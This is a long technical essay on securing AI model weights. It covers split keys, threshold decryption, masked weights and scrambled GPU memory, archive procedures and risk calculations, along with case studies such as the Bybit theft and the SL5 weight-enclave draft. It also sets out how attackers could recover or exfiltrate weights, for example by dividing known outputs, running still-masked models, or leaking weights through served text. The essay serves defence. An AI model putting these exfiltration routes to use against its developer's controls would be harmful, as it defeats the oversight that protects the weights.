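The combiner applies the usual coefficients and gets 14 × 29 + 23 × 11 + 61 × 96 = 6515, which is 16 modulo 97. This is correct, since 42 × 5 = 210 is also 16 modulo 97, and no machine had to rebuild the weight.

Anyone who knows both the input, 5, and the result, 16, can divide 16 by 5, modulo 97, and get the weight, 42. A real layer has thousands of weights for each output, so the attacker needs thousands of different inputs. A busy server with 128 requests in each batch and 160 passes a second processes about 20,000 inputs a second. At that rate, an attacker could need less than a second to recover the weights of a layer that takes 16,384 numbers as input.

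The machines must therefore keep all the intermediate results in shares too, which makes multiplication much harder. The shares of a weight and the shares of an intermediate result each lie on a quadratic curve. Their product lies on a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine, so all five machines must take part in every such multiplication and then exchange messages to get back to a quadratic. The functions between the layers aren't simple sums and products, so they need further exchanges.

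For a model with 100 layers, even one exchange per layer over intercontinental links with a 100-millisecond delay would take 10 seconds per token. Machines in the same building could be much faster, but a single burglary or power failure would then affect them all. Each share is at least as long as the weight, so the five machines together would store 2 TB instead of 400 GB. The method is more realistic for a small model used to protect something very valuable than for a large chatbot.

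### Masked weights on an untrusted GPU

A cheaper idea is to disguise the weights so that an unprotected GPU can do the multiplication while an enclave keeps the information needed to undo the disguise. Consider a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Original values | What the GPU receives or computes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 and 1 in the first row, 3 and 4 in the second | 5 and 10 in the first row, 13 and 27 in the second |
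| Inputs | 5 and 6 | −1 and 6 |
| Outputs | 16 and 39 | 55 and 149 |

The enclave replaces the first input with the difference of the two inputs, 5 − 6 = −1, and leaves the second unchanged. It has already adjusted the weights to compensate for this and to mix the outputs. The GPU returns 55 and 149, and the enclave recovers the real outputs by calculating 3 × 55 − 149 = 16 and 149 − 2 × 55 = 39. The GPU runs at full speed because it performs an ordinary multiplication. An attacker can't work out the original weights from the masked weights alone, since different weights with other masks could have produced the same numbers.

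Between layers, neural networks apply functions that act on each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. Applying these functions to mixed outputs gives the wrong result. The enclave can remove the mask after each layer, apply the function and mask the result again, but then data has to cross the bus hundreds of times per token. Asad and Grunseid's unmodified software lost more than a third of its throughput when the GPU had to wait for just one transfer per token.

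Alternatively, the enclave can use weaker masks that survive these functions, for example by only reordering the numbers and multiplying each by a positive factor. This requires far fewer transfers, but a thief doesn't have to recover the original weights if the disguised ones also work. A network whose internal numbers are reordered, with the weights adjusted to match, computes exactly the same function. The thief would lack only the masks on the first inputs and last outputs, and may be able to learn replacements for those by training on the model's public answers.

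A developer considering such a scheme should therefore check both whether someone could unmask the model and whether they could run it while it is still masked. A proof that the original weights stay secret rules out only the first.

### CloakLM and scrambled memory

CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, takes a different approach and makes stolen memory harder to interpret. Serving software normally places the weights in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them. Someone who copies the raw memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape it has. CloakLM interferes with this in three ways:

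- It shapes the traffic on the bus so that an attacker can extract less data from it.
- It shuffles weights within and between layers.
- It scatters the physical pages of memory that hold them.

The model's own software still finds everything through the GPU's address tables. Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models run at nearly normal speed without new hardware.

They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is fair. With pages of 2 MB, the 400 GB example occupies 200,000 pages. An attacker couldn't try every possible order but doesn't need to, because the values are unencrypted and different layers often have recognisably different ranges and patterns. If the developer has published an earlier version of the model, the attacker may be able to match pages against it. Each correct match makes the remaining ones easier, whereas a partly correct guess at an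 AES key doesn't help to find the rest of the key.

CloakLM also assumes that the operating system, the drivers and the serving software are trustworthy. An intruder in any of these can read the address tables and put the weights back in order. CloakLM can therefore hinder an attacker on a neighbouring machine or one recording traffic on the bus, but not the server's administrator.

It makes most sense on accelerators that have no confidential mode, or as an added measure where the HBM holds plaintext. An attacker who has probed eight GPU packages would then also have a large puzzle to solve. But the stolen weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the attacker can justify spending months on it, working safely from the copied data on their own computers.

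## Offline backups and archives

A split key suits an archived model much better than one in service. Nobody is running the archived weights, so they can stay encrypted on every machine that stores them, and the key can stay in pieces. A fleet of 1,000 servers needs the key 33 times a day, but the owner of an archive may need it only once in five years, so asking three holders to travel to one room is reasonable. If the restoration machine reads the 400 GB from a hard drive at 200 MB/s, decryption takes about 33 minutes, and the key is whole for roughly one minute in 79,000. For the rest of the time Shamir's proof applies, and the greater danger is that the owner can no longer recover the key.

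### Commitments to keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research that compares old models with new ones, and uncertainty about whether models have morally relevant preferences. It also wants to be able to make past models available again, so the archived weights must remain usable. Anthropic calls preservation low-cost, whereas the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

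Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company no longer exists.

A model's weights can stay in service after the model is retired. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the model remains available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, without promising the same for other models. Anthropic's documentation page *Model deprecations* says some platforms run by Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates, so a model that the developer has retired may still be running there, in copies that an archive key does not protect.

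In late November 2026, the same page repeated the preservation commitment and listed 25 models, six of them recently retired. If each were as large as the example, all 25 would take up 10 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive.

Comparable policies are hard to find. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise went further than anything he had seen from other AI labs. He also objected that it lasts only as long as the company does, and suggested arranging for others to take custody. The closest equivalent from OpenAI is a May 2025 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He said the company would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The post does not commit OpenAI to keeping the weights of other models, and a single drive would be a poor archive.

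The 2025 commitment doesn't specify how the company encrypts the weights or who can decrypt them. A developer with a similar commitment has to decide both.

### Creating the archive

For the example model, the work could go as follows:

1. An offline machine generates a new weight key and a new wrapping key, and encrypts the weights again.
2. It splits the wrapping key into five shares, any three of which are enough.
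3. It writes each share to two kinds of media, reads the shares back and tests them.
4. The holders take their shares to different places.
5. The developer stores the encrypted file and the wrapped weight key in at least three locations, none of which contains a share.
6. Someone records who holds which share, where, on what medium, who the substitute is and when the holder last checked it.
7. Three holders come back with their shares and restore the model on a second machine.
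8. If this works, the developer erases the keys and removes the old production copies.

The first step uses a new weight key because servers may have exposed the production key. Anyone who had copied the production key from a server's memory could also open an archive encrypted with it.

The machine should encrypt the file in pieces. AES in Galois/Counter Mode can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB in one operation, so a 400 GB file needs at least six pieces. Pieces of 1 GB are more practical, because a damaged spot on a disk then spoils only one piece, which the developer can replace from another copy.

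Three tests are enough to check all ten groups of three that five shares can form. The machine combines shares 1 and 2 with each of the other three in turn. The key and the first two shares fix the quadratic curve, so if every test returns the original key, all five shares lie on that curve. The tests must use shares read back from the finished media, because a printing error wouldn't show up in the machine's memory.

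A 32-byte share is 64 hexadecimal characters, so it fits on a sheet of paper or a steel plate. The holder also needs the share's number, the prime and the encoding. If the numbers on three shares are lost, the combiner can try all 60 ways of assigning them, but without the prime it can't calculate the key.

As with online share services, no single building or employer should hold more than two of the five shares. The developer might keep two shares, give two to a law firm, and give one to a university.

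This arrangement would keep the archive readable if the developer collapsed, because the law firm and the university have three shares between them. Those two could therefore also restore the model without the developer's consent if they obtained the encrypted file. If the developer kept three shares instead, it could always restore the model alone, but its collapse might make the archive unreadable. Every distribution of shares involves this tradeoff, since an archive can stay readable after a company collapses only if outsiders can decrypt it without the company. The developer can reduce the risk by depositing the outside copy of the file with a fourth organisation that is allowed to release it only if the developer becomes insolvent.

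A split key also makes legally required deletion easier. Once three of the five holders have destroyed their shares, nobody can rebuild the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless, including forgotten ones. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or the destroyed shares. However, three careless or hostile holders can also delete a model the developer promised to keep.

### The chance of losing three shares

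Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being lost in any year, and nobody replaces lost shares. A share survives ten years with a probability of 0.95^10, or 59.9%. The archive becomes unreadable if only two, one or none of the five survive:

23.2% + 7.8% + 1.0% = 32.0%

Now suppose the holders check their shares every year and replace any that are missing. The archive fails only if at least three shares disappear within the same year:

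10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.116%

Over ten years, that adds up to about 1.2%. The risk is 3.9% with checks every two years and 15% with checks every five years.

| Threshold | Ten-year risk, lost shares never replaced | Ten-year risk, yearly checks and replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 35% | 7.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 1.2% |
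| 4 of 5 | 67% | 20% |

Checks don't help a three-of-three split because the first loss is already fatal.

The 5% yearly chance of loss is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At 2%, the figures for three of five fall to 4.6% without replacement and 0.08% with it.

The calculation also assumes that the holders lose their shares independently. A flood, a merger after which nobody knows what the envelopes are for, or a fault in a batch of USB drives can remove several shares at once. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event destroys at least three shares, the ten-year risk with yearly checks rises from 1.2% to about 11%. Spreading the shares across different buildings, employers and media therefore protects the archive more than adding a sixth or seventh share would.

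Holders can check their shares each year without meeting. Each holder reads the share from its medium on an offline device, computes its hash and compares it with a recorded one. The holders of the DNSSEC recovery shares must similarly prove each year that they still have theirs. The hash of a random 32-byte number gives an attacker no practical help in finding the number.

Replacing a lost share requires the holders to meet. Three of them could recalculate it, but the original would still be valid if a stranger found it. It is safer to rebuild the wrapping key on the offline machine, split it along a new curve and destroy the remaining old shares. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost in a given year, at least one of the five is lost in about 23% of years, so the holders would meet every four or five years on average.

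### The 2025 IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, had to annul its 2025 election because nobody could decrypt the result. The association used Helios, an online voting system in which several trustees decrypt the result together. According to its announcement, reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, the three members of the election committee served as trustees, all three were needed to decrypt the result, and one had irretrievably lost his private key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies him as the cryptographer Moti Yung.

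The month-long vote was to fill seven positions. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had required all three keys because it considered collusion a greater risk than a lockout. Each trustee had generated a separate key pair, so there was no dealer who could have kept a copy.

The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December 2025, with the same electoral roll and candidates. NDTV reports that two of the three keys are now enough and that Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who resigned. The association also gave trustees clearer written procedures, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

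Lowering the threshold was probably the more important change. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key before the count, a three-of-three rule fails 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a two-of-three rule. In return, the association accepted that two trustees could now collude to read individual votes.

The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but a developer that loses the last readable copy of a leading model would have to repeat the whole training run and would still end up with different weights.

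### Azure Managed HSM's security domain

Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM, a cloud service that keeps customers' keys in HSMs, has quorum-protected recovery built in. A developer could use it for the archive's wrapping key while storing the encrypted weights elsewhere. The central element is the security domain, an encrypted file containing the secrets that a replacement HSM needs before it can read the customer's key backups. It works like this:

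1. The customer creates between three and ten RSA key pairs, ideally one for each holder.
2. The customer sends the public keys to the new HSM and chooses how many of the private keys recovery will require, with a minimum of two.
3. The HSM encrypts the security domain accordingly, and the customer downloads it. Until then, the HSM stays inactive, so nobody can start using it and postpone the backup.
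4. If the HSM is later destroyed, the customer creates a new one, which supplies a temporary exchange key.
5. A quorum of private keys decrypts the security domain on the customer's own computer, which encrypts it again to the exchange key.
6. The new HSM imports the file and then restores the customer's key backup.

Recovery needs the security domain, enough private keys and a backup of the HSM's contents. Microsoft doesn't have the private keys and can't help a customer who has lost too many of them. It advises customers to treat a lost security domain as compromised, since whoever finds the file might also obtain the private keys and the backup.

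In the fifth step, the customer's computer acts as the combiner, and an intruder on that computer could copy the decrypted security domain. Microsoft's command-line tool can run this step on an offline machine, and a developer should use that option.

The quorum is required only to recover the HSM. While the HSM is working, any account with the right permissions can use the wrapping key without the holders' approval, so a developer who wants a quorum for every restoration needs another control. The design is also better suited to keeping backups for a few years than for a few decades, because a customer can load the security domain only into Microsoft's service, which may not exist in 2050, and a large quantum computer could break the RSA keys that protect the file.

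### Holders who leave

If 15% of a company's staff leave each year, the chance that at least three of five original holders still work there after ten years is below 6%. Each share should therefore be assigned to a post rather than a person, with a named substitute and a handover before the holder's last day. At the handover, the successor reads the share and checks its hash. If the envelope is empty, the successor can still ask the departing holder, who is most likely to know why.

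A former holder may have kept a copy of their share, deliberately or by forgetting it in an old notebook. At the same rate of turnover, about 12 people would have held one of the five shares after ten years. Any three of them who had different shares could rebuild the wrapping key, even though no more than five people officially hold shares at once. After a new split, old copies no longer work with current shares but still work with one another, so the developer should split the key again before a third holder leaves.

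The list of holders also needs protection. A successor may need it to know whom to call, but a thief could use it to decide whom to rob or bribe. Each holder can keep a sealed copy, which also preserves the list if the developer's computers are lost.

### Obsolete media and software

Stored data often outlasts the machines that can read it. An LTO-9 tape drive, for example, reads only tapes of its own generation and the one before. The developer should therefore copy the encrypted file to new media every five years or so and compare the hashes. This doesn't require the key or the people who hold its shares, so ordinary storage staff can do it without being able to read the weights.

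The shares need similar care. Flash memory can lose data after years without power, and a smartcard from an HSM manufacturer may work only with that manufacturer's modules. A share printed on paper has neither problem, but anyone who sees it can photograph it, so it belongs in a numbered tamper-evident bag like those PTI uses for its cards.

A restored file of 400 billion numbers is useless without the software that runs it. The archive should include:

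- the code that defines the architecture
- the tokenizer, which converts text into the units that the model processes
- the serving software and the libraries it depends on
- the exact number format, since several 8-bit formats exist
- a set of test inputs with the outputs that the original model gave

Hashes can prove that the weights are unchanged, but only the test outputs show that the new software uses them correctly. Small differences are normal on different chips, so the record should also state how closely the outputs must match. The architecture is confidential too, so most of this material should be encrypted along with the weights. The decryption instructions must be kept in plain text outside the encrypted archive so that the holders can read them when they need them.

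Automated release to an attested enclave is a poor choice for an archive. If a program's measurement is approved in 2026, the processors that run the program may no longer get security updates by 2036, and researchers may have published ways to forge their attestations by then. People who meet in person to reassemble the key can judge the equipment available at the time.

### Restoration and re-encryption

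Holders who meet only every few years have little sense of what a normal request looks like. An attacker can pose as the developer and call them to a restoration at an address that suits the attacker. The written procedure should therefore state who may call a restoration, require each holder to confirm the request through contact details recorded earlier, and give every holder the right to refuse.

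The restoration machine should be newly bought and permanently offline, and several holders should check the hash of its startup disk. Both keys and the unencrypted weights are exposed in its memory during restoration, so the precautions for an ordinary combiner apply. If researchers only want to study the model, they can run it on an isolated machine in the same room. If the model is returning to public service, the offline machine should encrypt the weights under a new production key before anyone carries them out. That copy then has all the weaknesses of a running model.

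Rehearsals test whether the people, media and software still work together, but rebuilding the real key for practice would expose it needlessly. The developer can instead split a practice key among the same five holders and have them restore a harmless file once a year. When the holders must meet to replace a lost share, they can also decrypt a 1 GB piece of the real archive. This takes about five seconds, and a correct tag confirms that the shares, the wrapped weight key and the decryption software all work.

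After a full restoration, the developer should encrypt the archive under a new weight key and a new wrapping key, in case someone copied the old ones during the session. Earlier copies of the archive still open with the old keys, however:

| What the developer changes | What still opens an old copy of the archive |
|---|---|
| The shares | Any three shares from the same old set, or a copy of either key |
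| The wrapping key | The old wrapping key with the old wrapped weight key, or a copy of the weight key |
| The weight key and the file | A copy of the old weight key, or the old wrapping key with the old wrapped weight key |

The developer needs an inventory of every encrypted copy, including cloud backups and tapes retired during a move to new media. If it keeps three copies and re-encrypts them every five years, staff have to destroy 12 old copies over 20 years, plus any left over from changes of media. Destroying the old key shares also protects forgotten tapes, as long as nobody can then rebuild the key. It doesn't protect a tape from someone who copied the weight key during a restoration.

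## Calculating what the split adds

Splitting the key cuts the yearly risk of theft about 43-fold for an archive that nobody opens that year, but doesn't quite halve it for a model whose servers are as easy to compromise as a single key holder. The difference comes from attackers who can reach a machine where the key or the weights are in plain form, because they don't need any holder's help.

### Eight attackers and four arrangements

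A single key holder is the baseline for judging three ways of using a three-of-five split. The entries below rest on these assumptions:

- The single holder runs a key service that keeps the wrapping key in an HSM.
- The five share holders run separate services with separate administrators.
- With threshold decryption, an ordinary server combines the partial results.
- After the first row, the attacker already has the encrypted files.

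"All models" means every model under the same wrapping key. "Loaded models" means those that the affected machines load or run while the attacker is there.

| Attacker | One key holder | Shares combined on a server | Shares combined in an enclave | Threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of the encrypted file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing today |
| One dishonest holder | All models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
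| Three colluding holders | One is enough | All models | All models | All models |
| Administrator of one key or share service | All models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Intruder on the combiner | No combiner | All models | Nothing, if the enclave holds | Loaded models |
| Intruder on the serving machines | Loaded models | Loaded models | Loaded models | Loaded models |
| Physical attacker in the data centre | Loaded models | All models | All models | Loaded models |
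| Corrupted software build | Loaded models | All models | All models, if three holders approve it | Loaded models |

A thief who has only the file would have to break AES-256. The entry for threshold decryption includes the word "today" because a future quantum computer could unwrap the weight key if the developer used ElGamal alone.

The split makes the clearest difference against one dishonest holder or one administrator. Either can take everything from a single key service, but one share is useless on its own. The administrator's entry changes to "all models" if the same account controls three share services.

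Three colluding holders succeed in every version of the split. They can skip the attestation check, since they are the ones who perform it, and they can get around threshold decryption by pooling their shares to compute the private key.

An intruder on an ordinary combiner copies the wrapping key the next time a model is loaded. Running the combiner in an enclave keeps out an intruder who controls only the host. With threshold decryption, the combiner never receives the wrapping key, so an intruder there gets only the weight keys that pass through it, provided that the holders refuse requests for other models.

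The serving machines need the weights in all four arrangements, so splitting the key makes no difference on those machines. If they run enclaves, the intruder has to get inside one or exploit the approved software, but enclaves provide the same protection with a single key holder.

The physical attacker can reach the combiner and the serving machines but not the key holders' buildings. If the combiner is an ordinary machine, this attacker reads the wrapping key from its memory. If the combiner uses an enclave, the attacker collects the shares with a forged attestation. A single holder protects better against this attacker because the wrapping key stays in an HSM elsewhere.

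A corrupted build has similar effects. A combiner program altered by the attacker leaks the wrapping key, and altered serving software leaks the models it runs. Holders who compile the program themselves can catch the change before they approve it.

So splitting the wrapping key and rebuilding it in the data centre protects better against insiders but worse against some intruders. Threshold decryption and a separate wrapping key for each model each avoid this tradeoff.

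### The yearly risk of theft

Suppose an attacker compromises each holder with a probability of 5% a year, independently of the others. The attacker compromises the place where plaintext appears, meaning the combiner or the serving machines, with probability q. With one key holder, the developer avoids theft only if both the holder and that place stay secure, so the yearly risk is

1 − 0.95 × (1 − q).

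With a three-of-five split, the attacker needs at least three holders. That chance is 0.116%, the same as the chance of losing three shares in a year, because both calculations use 5% per holder. The yearly risk becomes

1 − 0.99884 × (1 − q).

| q | One key holder | Three of five | Reduction in percentage points | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 5.1% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
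| 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 0 (archive never opened that year) | 5% | 0.12% | 4.9 | 43 |

Splitting the key removes 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points of risk, depending on the row. The reduction looks far more impressive for an archive because little other risk remains.

Keeping q low is hard for a large fleet. With 1,000 servers, q reaches about 5% if each server has a one in 20,000 chance of yielding the weights in a year. Getting q down to 0.5% requires a chance of one in 200,000 per server. These figures assume separate attacks on each server, but a flaw in the serving software would affect all of them together.

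Raising the threshold hardly helps such a fleet. At q = 5%, a four-of-five split lowers the yearly risk from 5.1% to 5.0%. It also raises the chance of losing an archive's key over ten years from 1.2% to 20%, even with yearly checks.

The 5% for each holder is an assumption, and the benefit shrinks as the attacker gets stronger:

| Chance of compromising any one holder | Chance of compromising at least three of five |
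|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |

If an attacker has a more than 50% chance of compromising each holder, a three-of-five split is worse than one key holder, because the attacker will probably compromise at least three of the five. An intelligence service that can get into almost any ordinary company might have those odds. Against such an attacker, one very well protected HSM is safer than five weakly protected holders.

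If nobody refreshes the shares, the attacker's chance of stealing a particular share also grows, from 5% in one year to 22.6% over five, and the chance of collecting three reaches 8.0%. If the holders refresh their shares every year and destroy the old ones, the five-year risk falls to 0.6%.

### A failure shared by all the holders

The next step adds a 1% yearly chance of a single event that exposes every share, such as a flaw in a shared verifier program, a break-in at a shared identity system or a government order addressed to every holder.

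| q | Three of five, independent failures only | With a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 0 (archive) | 0.12% | 1.1% |

The archive's risk rises almost tenfold, and the split's advantage over a single holder falls from a factor of 43 to about 4.5. The single holder's risk stays at 5% because that figure already includes every way that holder can fail.

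Adding more shares does not reduce the risk of a shared failure. A four-of-seven split cuts the archive's risk from independent failures to 0.02%, but the 1% risk of a shared failure keeps the total at 1.02%. Reducing the shared risk to 0.2%, perhaps by giving the holders different verifiers and administrators, lowers the three-of-five total to 0.32%.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to network links between sites. It requires two encryption devices in series on every link, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one supplier's firmware doesn't expose the traffic. The draft sets this requirement only for those devices, but it makes at least as much sense for the machines that check attestations and release shares.

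### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although its wallet required three people to approve every transaction. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The thieves got the approvers to sign a transaction that none of them understood, rather than stealing their keys.

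Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack. Bybit used a web application called Safe{Wallet} to collect the signatures:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and added malicious code to the application.
2. The code did nothing unusual until one of Bybit's approvers opened a transaction from the targeted wallet.
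3. It then replaced the transaction with another one just before sending it for signature.
4. After the approver signed, the code put the original details back, so the next approver also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the substituted transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own, and they emptied the wallet.

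A careful reader might have noticed the false transaction on the approvers' signing devices, which received it, although Rivas and colleagues show that the true and false requests looked much alike, with most of the content in a long string of code. The operation type field differed, but Bybit had legitimately used the false request's type a month earlier.

A higher threshold would have added little protection, because the same altered page would have deceived the fourth and fifth approvers. In the calculation, the web application counts as a shared failure.

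Holders of a weight key face a similar problem, since nobody can recognise an altered combiner by reading its measurement. If all five holders read requests on a page the developer hosts, an intruder who changes the page can deceive all five. Each holder should therefore run the comparison on its own equipment.

Limiting what a holder can approve also helps. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers, which signing devices can display in readable form. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. Similarly, a share service could accept only requests to release a share for a named model to a registered machine. It could then show the holder the names in plain words.

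Attackers took about $285 million from Drift, another cryptocurrency platform, on 1 April 2026 by using approvals that didn't expire. According to the security company BlockSec (2026), they had induced two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign malicious transactions in advance. A feature of the Solana blockchain kept those signatures valid until the attackers used them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Drift found no evidence that anyone had stolen the members' secret recovery phrases.

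Automated share releases are less exposed to this because each attestation has to contain a fresh random number. A restart order that people sign with smartcards doesn't have that protection by default, so it should specify the model, the machine and a short validity period.

### Weight enclaves, bandwidth limits and dual authorisation

Some controls still work after the server has decrypted the weights. The most detailed proposals come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from several AI developers. SL5, the highest of five security levels RAND defined in 2024, is meant to withstand a state operation with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the standard in March 2026, and the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to its *The Security Level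 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5.

The draft places every machine that needs the weights in a *weight enclave*, a separate network in one building with no outside connection. This is different from the enclave inside a processor. Only software that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers and AI agents experiment on a larger, less restricted network outside. This arrangement reduces the chance that an intruder or a careless program reaches the weights.

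Hardware at the edge of the weight enclave also limits how fast data can leave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, because 400 GB takes a long time to send over a slow connection:

| Outbound limit | Time to send 400 GB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 5.3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 8.9 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 37 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 370 days |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a 32-byte key gets out in less than three milliseconds. The limit therefore protects the weights only if thieves can't get the encrypted file elsewhere. A developer who relies on a bandwidth limit should keep the encrypted copies behind it instead of in ordinary cloud storage, or make sure no software inside can read the weight key.

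Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open but note that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A busy server with the example model can produce about 20,000 tokens a second, or roughly 80 kB if we assume four bytes per token. An intruder who replaced all of that text with weights would need about 58 days to send the whole 400 GB model from one server. But 1,000 servers together produce 400 GB of text in about 83 minutes, so an overall limit can't protect a fleet that serves the public at this scale.

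The draft is mainly for models a company uses internally, for example to automate its own research. It suggests removing a model's hidden reasoning before sending out the answers. If reasoning accounts for nine-tenths of the tokens, the limit can be ten times lower, and stealing the weights through one server's traffic would then take about 580 days.

Slowing the theft makes a split key more valuable. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of getting into the serving machines, and the defenders stop four out of five thefts before the whole file has left, so q falls from 5% to 1%. The yearly risk then falls from 5.1% to 1.1% with a three-of-five split, but only from 9.75% to about 6% with a single key holder.

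Under this isolation, weight enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, so staff have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

Dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action, covers operations on the models and on the keys that protect them. At least one of the two must have the highest internal clearance. The draft names split-knowledge cryptography as one way to enforce the rule, so a split key can be part of an SL5 design. The rule's strength depends on who may approve. If each person has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that two designated people are both compromised is 0.25%. If any two of five people may approve, the chance that at least two of the five are compromised is 2.3%, about 20 times the chance for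 at least three of the five.

A weight key protects only one route to the model, but dual authorisation can also cover commands to export the weights, changes to the bandwidth limit and unescorted entry to the machine room. Holders who want their quorum to protect the model should check which of these actions a single administrator can still perform.

### Routes to the weights and reported thefts

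RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It found real cases of most of them. The list is more than two years old, but the SL5 Task Force still builds on it, and it gives a rough idea of how much of the problem of weight theft a split key addresses.

| Category | Number of routes | Effect of a split key |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Little, if the code runs where the weights are |
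| Stolen or misused credentials | 4 | Helps, if the credentials control fewer than three holders |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Helps only if the holders use different systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | None against an unencrypted copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | None against copying through the model's answers |
| Eavesdropping, side channels and access to isolated networks | 3 | Little |
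| Physical access | 7 | Helps against theft of a share, not of a running server |
| Supply chain | 3 | Helps only if the holders have different suppliers |
| Bribery, extortion and other human routes | 5 | Helps, if they reach fewer than three holders |

On this reading, a split directly hinders about nine of the 38 attack routes, the ones that rely on credentials or people. That count understates the split's value, because the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about many physical and state-level attacks.

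*AI Security Priorities* puts more emphasis on protecting weights in use than on dividing control of keys, which none of its top ten priorities addresses. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's secret weights in 2025 or 2026. The leaks that RAND counted involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and Mistral had supplied its model to a customer. A split key wouldn't have stopped a recipient who already had usable weights from passing them on.

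Several recent incidents came close to the subject without involving weights:

- In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that this took less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).
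- In January 2026, US prosecutors won the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Department of Justice says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account over about a year.
- In September 2026, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of copying American models by distillation, as summarised in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, so it requires neither the weight file nor its key.

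The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the 5% figures are too high. RAND points out that the most capable attackers often stay undetected for years and that many known state operations never become public. In the Google case, one employee took valuable material for months, which is the kind of theft a quorum is meant to prevent.

### Whether to spend on the holders or the servers

The case for splitting the key is that it removes nearly all of a 5% yearly risk at low cost. Starting from one key holder and q = 5%, splitting lowers the yearly risk by 4.6 percentage points, whereas halving q lowers it by only 2.4. Five small share services, or five smartcards, cost far less than securing 1,000 servers. One split wrapping key can also cover dozens of models, most of which aren't running at any given time and so are at risk mainly through the key holders.

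After the split, however, almost all the remaining risk is on the serving machines. At q = 5%, five incorruptible holders would lower the total risk only from 5.1% to 5.0%, while halving q would lower it to 2.6%. A developer who has already split the key should therefore spend the next million dollars on protecting the serving machines with smaller approved software, physical guards, faster detection and limits on outbound data.

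The calculation may also overstate the benefit of splitting the key, because it treats attacks on holders and servers as independent events, while a determined thief picks the easier route. If a thief who can try only one route has a 5% chance against a single key holder and a 5% chance against the servers, splitting the key leaves the risk at 5%, because the thief will attack the servers. If the chance against the servers is only 0.5%, the same split cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

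Each model fits some attackers. A disgruntled key holder relies on the access they already have and probably can't break into the servers instead, so splitting the key stops that theft outright. An intelligence service can choose among many routes, so splitting the key protects a deployed model's weights from it only to the extent that the servers are also hard to attack.

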